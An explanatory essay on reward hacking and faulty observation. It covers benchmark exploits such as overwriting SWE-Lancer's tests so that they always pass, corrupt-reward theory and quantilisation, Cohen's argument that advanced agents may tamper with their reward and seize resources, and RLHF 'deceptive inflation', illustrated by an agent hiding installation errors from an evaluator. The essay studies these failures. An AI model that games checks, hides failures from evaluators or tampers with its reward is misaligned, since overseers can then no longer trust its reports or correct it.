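Suppose one attempt in 10,000 triggers a fault in the checker. An engineer who looks at a few hundred attempts will probably not see it, but a search that makes 30,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Once is enough, because the search can then copy the attempt that succeeded.

How much the fault matters also depends on how hard the real task is. At the same fault rate, only 0.1% of passes are false if one attempt in ten really succeeds, but 99% are false if one in a million does. Feldt was therefore right to be suspicious when he quickly succeeded on a problem he had thought difficult.

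Repeated selection then increases the fault's share. Suppose one program in 10,000 exploits the fault and leaves twice as many copies as the others in each generation. After 14 generations such programs make up 62% of the population, and after 20 generations 99%. An error rate measured in the first generation is therefore almost no guide to the rate in the twentieth. The 98% figure for Crafter was of so little use for the same reason. It described the test set, while training kept moving the agents towards situations outside it. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a reward model for robots made far fewer false positives on 40 hand-labelled runs when it had to be at least 80% confident of success. The improvement on those runs doesn't show which errors a policy would find after long training against the stricter reward model.

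Using a test to remove unwanted agents can favour those it measures wrongly, because it removes the ones it measures correctly. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured every mutant in a separate test environment and removed those that were faster than their parents. The copying rate stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the surviving organisms stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. He made the inputs random, but the organisms then performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. The problem went away only when he tracked copying rates along each line of descent.

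According to CriticHack, the robot learned to open the wrong drawer because training shifts a policy towards outcomes that score higher than the ones they can replace. Most of the robot's failures made little progress and scored low, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored much higher.

In an invented example, the robot opens the right drawer in 30% of runs (score 1), opens the wrong one in 5% (score 0.8), and fumbles in the other 65% (score 0.1). Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by its score, then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 100%.

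| Outcome | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 30% | 74.1% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| Wrong drawer | 5% | 9.9% | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| Fumble | 65% | 16.0% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

At first, the wrong drawer becomes almost twice as common because it replaces many of the fumbles. Once the fumbles are nearly gone, it slowly becomes less common, mainly as the right drawer replaces it. So a reward model can rank every outcome correctly and still make a particular failure more frequent, at least for a time. *CriticHack* notes that its rule needs only runs from the initial policy, so engineers can apply it before they train anything.

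### Random errors and errors that stay put

Some experiments with language models seem to contradict all this, because they find that training tolerates quite bad checkers. In a common training method, the model produces several answers to the same question, a checker marks each one, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* writes ρ⁺ for the probability that a wrong answer passes and ρ⁻ for the probability that a right answer fails. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong answer earns ρ⁺, so the difference between them is

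J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If ρ⁺ is 0.1 and ρ⁻ is 0.2, J is 0.7, and swapping the two rates doesn't change it. On this account, the two kinds of error are equally harmful, and right answers keep their advantage as long as J is above zero.

In experiments, false positives have mostly lowered scores more than false negatives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks with different rates of random error in the checker. The peak score was 0.878 with 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. But when the lower rate was 15% instead of 5%, the run with more false positives did better, at 0.886 to 0.860. Nearly all of these results come from single runs, and the paper concludes that they don't establish a general preference for either error. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) averaged three runs on mathematics problems and found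 a small difference. A standard method scored 48.4 with a clean checker, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives.

These experiments leave out the most important feature of the side street, that the error is always in the same place. Suppose a question has 1,000 equally likely wrong answers, and ten of them always pass. The false-positive rate, ρ⁺, is 1%, so if the checker never rejects a right answer, J is 0.99 and the checker looks almost perfect. But each of those ten answers gets the same reward as the right one. If one of them is easier to produce, the model will tend to settle on it, and the reward won't move it away. Because ρ⁺ is an average over the wrong answers the model actually gives, it rises towards 100% as the model moves towards the ten, and J falls towards zero, even though the checker is unchanged.

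*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies such persistent errors in the tests used to reward code-writing programs. It cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which random false positives only held back a model's performance, while systematic ones could make it collapse. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate. The errors of real checkers usually follow a pattern. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), language models used as judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones, for example because of an unexpected format. A rule-based checker is therefore less likely to lead a search to a wrong answer, though it may slow learning.

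The same problem arises without any training, when someone generates answers until one passes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also cites work from 2024 showing that false positives limit the accuracy of this method however much computing power is available. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct and a 1% chance of being wrong but passing anyway, half of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts make it more likely that an answer will pass, but an accepted answer is still as likely to be wrong as right.

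### Are these just reward errors?

Many of these cases arguably have little to do with sensing, and the designers simply rewarded the wrong thing. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty rewards without referring to faulty sensors. Some give the wrong weight to one part of the goal. Some replace the goal with a different quantity, such as the speed of cars instead of their journey times. Others measure the right quantity over too small an area, such as the speed of traffic only near a junction. KernelBench's test of a single data shape would fit in the last group.

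The reward alone doesn't show whether the error is in the observation function or the reward function, but the designers' assumptions do. If a list of the readings that each state produces would surprise the designers, they misspecified the observation function. If they would expect every reading and be surprised only by the resulting scores, the error is in the reward function.

| Case | State | Reading | What the optimiser gained, or could gain | Fault |
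|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier brakes | Enormous force | Zero force | Fitness score | Observation function |
| Pokémon GO | Phone lying still | Wandering positions | Kilometres | Observation function |
| CVE-Bench log | Pause command never ran | Command in the log | Successful attacks | Observation function |
| WebArena judge | Empty reply | "Correct" | Tasks passed | Observation function, if the judge counts as a sensor |
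| Wrong drawer | A different drawer open | High progress score | Reward | Observation function, if the reward model counts as a sensor |
| KernelBench | Program fails on other shapes | Correct output on the tested shape | Programs accepted | Misleading observation or reward function |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model found the answer in hidden code | Correct answer | Tasks completed | Misleading observation |
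| GenProg sorting | Nothing sorted | Empty list | Tests passed | Reward function |
| τ-bench | Customer got no help | Database unchanged | Tasks passed | Reward function |
| GenProg files | Wrong output, answer files deleted | No difference from the answers | Tests passed | Corruption |
| SWE-Lancer | Requested feature missing | Replacement tests pass | Tasks passed | Corruption |

Zhu and colleagues also examined the benchmark SWE-Lancer, which kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent could overwrite the test files without the password, so it could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100% without completing any task.

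The objection is right about τ-bench and the empty list, since the idle agent did leave the database unchanged and the list was in fact empty. It is wrong about the brakes, because no sensible scoring rule for a force of zero would have helped. The CVE-Bench log is harder to classify, because it accurately recorded the text of each query. But the checker relied on the false assumption that a logged command had run. By Everitt and Hutter's standard, this is misspecification even though the log worked properly.

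Pokémon GO stopped being a case of misspecification to the extent that its developers understood the drift. They may not have expected drift to add up to kilometres at first, but by January 2017 they evidently knew that it did, although drift on the 34th floor may still have surprised them. If they went on rewarding drift they understood, they were making a choice about the reward.

The wrong-drawer case is the hardest to classify, because a vision-language model both interprets the picture and assigns the score. The error is in the sensing if the model counts as a sensor for whether the robot has carried out the instruction, but in the scoring if the camera is the sensor, since its images may be accurate. Engineers can apply this distinction by asking whether a better view would help. *SOLE-R1* lists three common mistakes by reward models: they miss brief events, they can't tell what state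 an object is in when the view is incomplete, and they give moderate scores when something merely looks close to finished. More frames or a second camera could help with the first two, but would do little for the third, or for a model that scores the wrong drawer highly even when the images clearly show which one is open.

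## What an agent can learn about its real goal from faulty measurements

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They analyse this sensory error alongside the boat that circles for points, an agent that hijacks its own reward channel, and an agent that misreads its supervisor's actions. Their model describes only the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it should receive, so it treats faults in sensing and scoring the same way. They ask how much of its real goal the agent could work out from such rewards.

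Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process or CRMDP, adds one component to an ordinary decision process. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C takes the state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent receives there, so the observed reward is

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

In most states, Cₛ leaves the true reward unchanged. In the shower it turns every true reward into 1, and in the car park in the GPS car example it turns a true reward of 0 into 1. "Corruption" is broader here than in "observation corruption" because it doesn't require the agent to have changed anything.

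The measure of performance is regret, which is the true reward an agent misses because it doesn't know which world it is in:

regret = total true reward of the best policy for that world − total true reward of the agent's policy

These totals are undiscounted, and most of the results concern the average per step over a very long run. A car that stays in the side street misses a reward of 1 at every step, the largest regret possible. Worst-case regret is the regret in whichever possible world is worst for the agent's policy.

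### A known position and a doubtful reward

An agent in a CRMDP always knows which state it is in and is uncertain only about the reward. The GPS car, by contrast, has a reward rule that correctly describes arrival, but it learns its position only from a faulty receiver. To apply the results to the car, suppose that it can also work out its position from a wheel counter and a map, while the receiver still determines its reward. Suppose too that it can learn the passenger's destination only from the reward. This second assumption is needed because a car that knew both the address and its own position could compute the true reward, and Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues note that their results don't apply when the exact relation between observed and true reward is known.

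They leave open what happens if the state is hidden, the signal about the state is itself wrong, or the agent can change the corruption function, for instance by building a delusion box.

Some recent work deals with wrong information about the state. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (2026) studies small drones that have to keep apart when their GPS signals are degraded or fake. The drones act on wrong positions, but their reward depends on the true ones, so a drone gains nothing by seeking out a false position. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) studies a learner that, at each step, has one fixed probability of receiving an arbitrary reward and another of receiving an arbitrary next state.

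Repeated visits help against random errors of this kind, but not in the car park, where every reward is false. Neither paper covers a car whose position and reward both come from a receiver that is always wrong in the same place.

### Two worlds with the same data

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues first prove a "no free lunch" theorem: without some assumption about the fault, no agent can be sure of doing well. The proof pairs every world with a mirror world. The true reward in the mirror world is 1 − Ṙ(s), so the best places become the worst. Its corruption function undoes this reversal before applying the original one, C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x). The observed reward therefore stays the same:

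C⁻ₛ(1 − Ṙ(s)) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

For the GPS car, the two worlds look like this:

| Place | True reward | True reward in the mirror world | Observed reward in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car park | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the mirror world, the passenger is happy anywhere except at the supposed destination, and the observed reward is correct only in the car park.

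The car receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Whatever it does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. If it waits at the destination, it gets 1 in the ordinary world and 0 in the mirror world. If it splits its time equally between the destination and the car park, it gets ½ in each. The best policy for either world gets 1 per step, so the car's two regrets also add up to 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more. The general theorem is that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

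The worst-case regret is often higher than the minimum the theorem guarantees. Suppose the car can move freely between n places, and only one has a true reward of 1. If any corruption function is possible, the observed rewards contain no information about which place it is. The car's best worst-case strategy is to spend equal time in each place, which gives a regret of 1 − 1/n, or 0.93 for the 14 positions on the GPS road.

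The robot has the same difficulty. It might decide that the reward in the shower is false and bake cakes instead, but the false reward may be the one for baking.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since allowing every possible corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. Anyone would reject the mirror world as a description of a taxi passenger because of what they know about passengers and receivers. That knowledge is not in the car's data, so the designers have to supply it as assumptions.

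### Treating the reward only as evidence

A natural assumption is that most states are free of faults. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues let the designers declare some states safe, such as those in the laboratory where they built the robot, and limit how many of the remaining "risky" states are faulty to a number q. They don't assume that observed rewards are always close to true ones, because the errors in all their examples are large. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other and stay there as long as it likes. Good states are common in this environment, with at least half of the risky states, for example, having a true reward of ½ or more.

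They then compare two agents that use Bayes' rule to learn about the world. The RL agent maximises observed reward, like the rewarded car. The CR agent maximises expected true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence about it. If the CR agent learned that a place was faulty, it would stay away, so one might expect it to do much better. Theorem 16 shows that both agents can have a long-run regret per step of

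1 − 1/|S_risky|

where |S_risky| is the number of risky states. The conference version of the paper gives 1 − 1/|S|, which is the same when no states are safe.

Suppose that there are ten parking places near the passenger's door, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and that at most two of these rewards are faulty. The CR car tries every place and settles on the one that its prior beliefs make most attractive, say the one with an observed reward of 1. If faults have swapped the observed rewards of the best and worst places, the car's choice has a true reward of 0.1, and the place with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1.

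This world has only two faulty places and its true rewards still run from 0.1 to 1, so it meets all the assumptions. The car sees the same rewards as before and makes the same choice. It misses out on 0.9 of reward at every step, which is 1 − 1/10. With 100 places it would miss out on 0.99, even with only two faulty places. If the car's prior favoured a different place, that choice would be the worst in some similar world.

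The CR car may still do well on average, because it has made the best choice according to its prior, and such a swap will be rare if that prior is sensible. But if a swap does occur, the car will never detect it, because every further reward in the place it favours looks just like the earlier ones.

The GPS car finds two places with an observed reward of 1. Even if it knows that at most one of them is faulty, it can't tell which from the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, it prefers to arrive early, so it chooses the car park unless it considers the car park less than 48% as likely to be genuine as the destination. A CR car that considers both places equally likely to be genuine therefore ends up in the side street, just like a car that pursues only the observed reward.

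### Asking about a place from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the reward of a state only when it is in that state. If its reward sensor fails there, it has no other measurement to check the reading against. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state can observe the reward of another. They write R̂ₛ(s′) for the reward of state s′ as observed from state s, and set it to # if the agent can't observe that reward from s.

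Their example has two states and at most one faulty vantage point. Each pair in the table gives the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order.

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, either reading could be false, so the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both to be false. With decoupled feedback, the agent observes the same pair of rewards, (0, 1), from both states. Any other pair would require the observations from both states to be faulty, so only (0, 1) remains possible.

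A GPS receiver can't supply this sort of feedback because it only measures its own location. Suppose instead that the car can phone the passenger and ask for a rating of any place, but bad reception in the car park turns every rating into a 1. When the car calls from the car park, it gets a rating of 1 for both the car park and the destination. When it calls from the destination, it gets 0 for the car park and 1 for the destination. The car knows that ratings are faulty in at most one of the places it calls from, but it doesn't know which, so it still can't tell whether the passenger wants to be in the car park. If it also calls from the passenger's home and gets a 0 for the car park, it has two ratings of 0 against one rating of 1 and can reject the 1 as false.

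According to Theorem 19, an agent can learn every true reward if it can assess each state from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. If more than 2q states provide ratings and at most q of them are faulty, most of the ratings are correct. When either condition holds, a CR agent's average regret falls towards zero. Meeting one of these conditions is sufficient but not always necessary. In the two-state example, only 2q states provide ratings, but the agent can still learn the true reward because those ratings happen to agree.

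The theorem guarantees success within a finite time, but that time could be extremely long. The proof bounds the expected number of steps by 4D|A|²ᴰ|S|³, where D is the longest journey between two states, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For the GPS road, with 14 positions, three actions and a longest journey of 13 steps, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁷ steps. It is so high because the agent in the proof wanders at random. A car that had a map and could choose which places to ask about would need very few steps.

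Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues use the condition to compare several ways of teaching an agent what to value. Stories can describe almost any situation, and the agent can hear them in many places, so they could provide enough vantage points. The agent could receive careful human evaluations in the laboratory, which would serve as a safe state. They conclude that both methods can overcome sensory faults under reasonably realistic assumptions.

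They are less confident about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the goal from a supervisor's actions, because those actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. In one example, the supervisor wants to move from state 2 to state 1 but succeeds only half the time. A sensory fault in state 2 makes the agent see the supervisor trying to stay. These observations also fit a supervisor who really wants to stay in state 2 and succeeds half the time. If the agent considers faults unlikely, it concludes that the supervisor prefers state 2 and stays there permanently. The agent could perceive the supervisor correctly in state 1, but the supervisor's actions there don't affect which state comes next, so the agent learns nothing about the preference from them.

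Collecting feedback from more locations helps only if the error varies with the agent's location. If the passenger has remembered the wrong address, the car gets the same wrong rating wherever it is. A fleet of cars that compared readings would have a similar problem if every car had the same receiver bug. Even with decoupled feedback, an agent can't tell a world without faults from one in which every state is faulty in the same way.

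*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of how AI systems learn from rewards, lists decoupled feedback among the approaches against reward hacking worth exploring, and cites 2020 work by Uesato and colleagues.

### Choosing at random among high scores

An agent with no second source of information can still avoid relying completely on the highest score. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, does this by choosing at random among good options. In the simplest version from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

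If good states are as common as they assume, at least (1 − δ)|S| states make the list. At most q of these are faulty and may be worth nothing, while the others have a true reward of at least δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

Raising the threshold makes the genuine states on the list better but leaves fewer of them, so a faulty one is more likely to come up. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits the regret to

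1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If one state in 1,000 is faulty, δ is 0.968 and at least 32 states are on the list. The agent picks the faulty one at most about 3% of the time, and its regret is at most about 0.06. The limit on regret rises to 0.19 if 1% of states are faulty and to 0.53 if 10% are. For the ten parking places with two faults, it is 0.69, compared with 0.9 for the CR car.

Choosing at random helps because inflated rewards are among the highest, so an agent that seeks the highest reward goes straight to them. If faults occurred in random states, choosing at random would make no difference. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues suggest that an agent willing to give up about 20% of its observed reward could therefore choose among many ways of winning.

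The GPS road has too few good places for the guarantee to apply. Any threshold above zero leaves only the destination and the car park on the list, so the car in effect chooses each with probability ½ and has a regret of ½. That is better than always choosing the car park, but arriving only half the time would still be unacceptable to passengers. If any of nine spaces outside the destination counted as arrival, the car would choose correctly nine times out of ten.

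How well random choice works depends on whether the agent picks a place or a route. If 99 routes lead to the car park and one leads to the destination, a random route nearly always ends in the car park, whereas a random choice between the two places picks the destination half the time. Ordinary methods of adding randomness to an agent's actions favour places that many routes lead to, as Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues show with a similar example. They also define a version of random choice among places for agents that can't stay in one state. It favours policies whose reward comes from many different states, but it has to evaluate every possible policy, so they present it only as theory.

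### One faulty tile in a grid

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested these ideas in a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. One faulty tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Empty tiles gave 0.1. The researchers ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, took a random action 10% of the time. The softmax version chose actions at random, with higher estimates making an action more likely.

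| Agent | Observed reward, one goal | True reward, one goal | True reward, two goals | True reward, four goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

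The Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the faulty tile, however many goals there were. The quantilising agent's observed reward was usually about as high as the Q-learning agent's, but its true reward was much higher, especially when there were more goals.

If the agent chose uniformly at random among the goal tiles and the faulty tile, its average true reward would be 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are fairly close to these values. With one goal, two of the three results are far lower, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference over 100 runs. The threshold can't explain it either, because all three thresholds admit the same two tiles and exclude the empty ones. The agent in the experiment therefore probably explored or chose differently from the one in the definition, so the figures for one goal are weak evidence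 about which threshold is best.

Individual runs also differed widely from the average, because an agent that picks the faulty tile stays there. With four goals and δ = 0.8, the standard deviation was 0.32. With quantilisation, a single car gambles once, and more time doesn't improve its result.

### Comparing the agent with a known policy

A more recent approach to limiting optimisation starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers an observed reward that correlates with the true reward as long as the agent follows the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the observed reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. One remedy is to keep the optimised policy close to the reference, particularly if the correlation is weak.

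Suppose a human driver spends 30% of the time at the destination, 1% in the car park where the sensor wrongly registers arrival, and the rest elsewhere. The observed and true rewards then have a correlation of 0.98. Yet a car that follows the policy maximising observed reward parks in that car park and gets no true reward. The correlation depends on the driver's habits, so it is a poor guide to the true reward of a car that behaves differently.

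*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses separate feedback to correct a faulty reward, and proves under its assumptions that the corrected reward can't lead to hacking in this sense. The guarantee depends on how good the reference policy is. If that policy is a human driver who often gets lost, a car can match the driver's true reward and still often fail to arrive.

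*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) instead compares the agent with its own earlier policy. A change of policy counts as reward hacking if it raises the observed reward and lowers the true reward. A car that used to drive to the destination and now parks in the side street meets this definition. If a car that has never reached the destination learns the same behaviour, the result is just as useless to the passenger, but the change doesn't count because the car had no true reward to lose.

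### The number on the box and the number in the camera

The CR agent's designers have told it that its true reward may differ from the reward it receives. An ordinary reinforcement learner has not been told this. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced learner of this kind may conclude that its goal is the reward signal itself.

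In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. In the agent's experience, the reward has always equalled both the number on the box and the number the camera sees, so either could explain the reward. In the *Hear This Idea* podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls these two explanations the distal and the proximal model, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera is.

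An agent can use an experiment to find out whether its reward depends on the number on a box or on the number a camera sees. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes an agent that puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so the reward doesn't depend on the number on the box. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees. Its reasoning is correct, because its reward does depend on the camera.

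The GPS car performs the same experiment by accident when it first enters the car park. Until then, rewarding the car for being at the destination would have given the same results as rewarding it for a reading that shows the destination. In the car park, the car gets the reward without being at the destination, so only the second explanation fits. A CR car would instead infer that one of its rewarded places may be faulty. The two cars draw different conclusions from the same rewards because their designers built in different assumptions about what a reward is.

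Cohen sets out six assumptions in the interview. The agent must:

- form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do
- plan rationally under uncertainty and value information
- have no overwhelming initial bias towards the box explanation
- be able to test the explanations cheaply
- have some way of gaining enough power to secure its reward
- be able to beat less capable opponents who try to stop it

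If all of these hold, Cohen and his co-authors expect the agent to take control of the world's resources to protect the camera. The GPS car doesn't need that control, because it only has to reach a car park where its receiver already shows the destination.

How far ahead the agent looks affects whether the test is worthwhile. Suppose that the box always shows 0.6, that the agent gets no reward during the five steps the test takes, and that it can permanently show the camera a 1 if the camera explanation is right. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent should run the test if it gives the camera explanation a probability of more than 8%. With 0.999, a probability of 1% is enough. With 0.9, the test isn't worthwhile even if the agent is certain of the result, because it would lose more reward during the five steps than it could gain afterwards. Cohen accepts that his argument doesn't apply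 to sufficiently short-sighted agents.

The GPS car has less to gain from looking far ahead, because the destination also gives a reward of 1 per step and the car park only gives it sooner. Suppose the car could try the car park first and drive on to the destination if it gets no reward there. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worthwhile if the car thinks there is more than a 30% chance of a reward in the car park. With a discount factor of 0.99, the chance must be more than 45%. So a long planning horizon encourages the test only when the signal can lead to much more reward than the real goal can.

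Cohen also accepts that the argument fails for a chess program, because "I get a reward for winning" is a much simpler explanation than one that involves a planet, a computer and a way to interfere with that computer. But an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its job needs very little extra to represent the camera explanation.

One of the interviewers suggests teaching the agent the difference by covering the box during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that this message also has to reach the agent through a physical signal, such as a button. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He thinks repeated complications like this might make the camera explanation so complex that the agent ignores it, and he would like researchers to investigate this.

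Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* raises a more basic objection, that training with rewards need not produce an agent that cares about reward. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what each game rewards, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that an agent could become far better than people at getting reward without trying to get it.

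This is a good answer for agents that have to discover new goals while they work, but a weaker one for an agent that finished training before it went into use and no longer receives rewards. Cohen acknowledges that such an agent may be unable to test its explanations, and expects it to be of limited use in some settings. It might still be useful enough in a taxi, since the passenger can enter an address.

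The interviewers also raise human evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making most of them care much about that as a goal. Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser that can only learn from lives people have lived. It has not had time to adapt human behaviour to sperm banks, for example. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could train an agent on imagined situations before they happened. This makes evolution a poor guide to such algorithms, but it doesn't establish that they will produce agents that pursue the signal. That depends on whether their training, real or imagined, includes cases where the box and the camera show different numbers, and on which number the training rewards in those cases.

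## When the observer is a human evaluator

In 2017, OpenAI researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched videos of its attempts, and the hand learned from their judgements. It ended up hovering between the camera and the ball, where it seemed to be holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that evaluators sometimes believed the hand had grasped the ball and gave it positive feedback.

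This is a false arrival, with a video in place of the GPS reading. Like the misled car, the evaluators drew the wrong conclusion from what they saw. The hand gained from the false reading, as the rewarded car did, whether or not anything in its network represented the trick.

Everitt and Hutter list the case under misleading human observations. The camera worked and nobody had altered the video, but it didn't show how far the hand was from the ball. The case could also count as misspecification by their standard, which is a mismatch with what the designers assumed. If the designers treated the evaluator's verdict as the reading and assumed that people would report a grasp only when there was one, they misspecified the function from hand positions to verdicts, because people also reported grasps that hadn't happened. If they knew that people could be fooled from that angle and used a single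 camera anyway, there was no mismatch.

### A person who judges from a partial view

The hand's training was an early example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers now also use to train chatbots. In a simple version, a person compares two attempts at a task and picks the better one. A program uses many such choices to estimate a reward for each attempt, and the agent trains on those rewards.

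The standard method assumes that the person sees everything that matters. If they do, and if they choose between trajectories (sequences of states) in the way the method assumes, then enough comparisons determine the return of every trajectory, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. A trajectory's return is the total reward the person would give it if they saw all of it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens if the person sees only part of each trajectory. In their model, the person receives a sequence of observations o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about which trajectory s produced it. The person's estimate of the return is an average over that belief:

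Ĝ(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

They prefer o to another sequence o′ with probability

σ(β(Ĝ(o) − Ĝ(o′))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β measures how reliably they pick the option they think is better. With β = 1 and a difference of 2, they pick it 88% of the time. Lang and colleagues regard this as an optimistic model of people, and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

Standard RLHF treats each choice as a judgment of the trajectory that actually happened, although the person was judging the one they believed had happened. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, the method learns the return Ĝ(O(s)), which is how good the trajectory looks to the person. This return is the observed reward of earlier sections, except that it also depends on what the person believes happened. The agent itself sees the full state.

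### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A person can overrate or underrate a trajectory. Lang and colleagues call the excess of apparent over true return the overestimation error, and the shortfall the underestimation error. They write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for the averages of these errors under a policy π, J(π) for its average true return and J_obs(π) for its average apparent return. Their two failures compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

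- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. Describing the past week's work would take only 15 minutes, leaving 45 for planning, but the student spends the whole hour on it. This leaves the adviser better informed but is a poor use of the meeting.

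Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF favours a policy that is not truly best over one that is, the favoured policy must show at least one of these failures. The reason is that for any policy

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

The favoured policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger than the best policy's. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error than the best policy. Either condition, combined with how the two policies' returns compare, meets one of the definitions.

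A policy can be "deceptive" here without intention in Ward and colleagues' sense. The definition compares averages, regardless of why the agent acts as it does, so it also covers a policy that found the trick through random exploration.

### The hidden error message

In the main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs the drivers. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can stop after the drivers, install CUDA normally, or install it with a command that discards error messages. A successful CUDA installation appears in the log whether or not the command discards error messages.

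Installing the drivers is worth 1. Trying to install CUDA as well adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails, and hiding a failure subtracts another 1. If the log confirms the drivers but doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent stopped after the drivers (worth 1) or it hid a CUDA failure (worth −5). An evaluator who considers these equally likely values the outcome at −2. A failure shown in the log is worth −4, so hiding it makes the outcome look better even though it is actually worse.

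| After installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5. Hiding errors would stop being advantageous only if the evaluator were more than 5/6 (83%) sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

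More suspicion doesn't always help, though. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

| After installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.86 |

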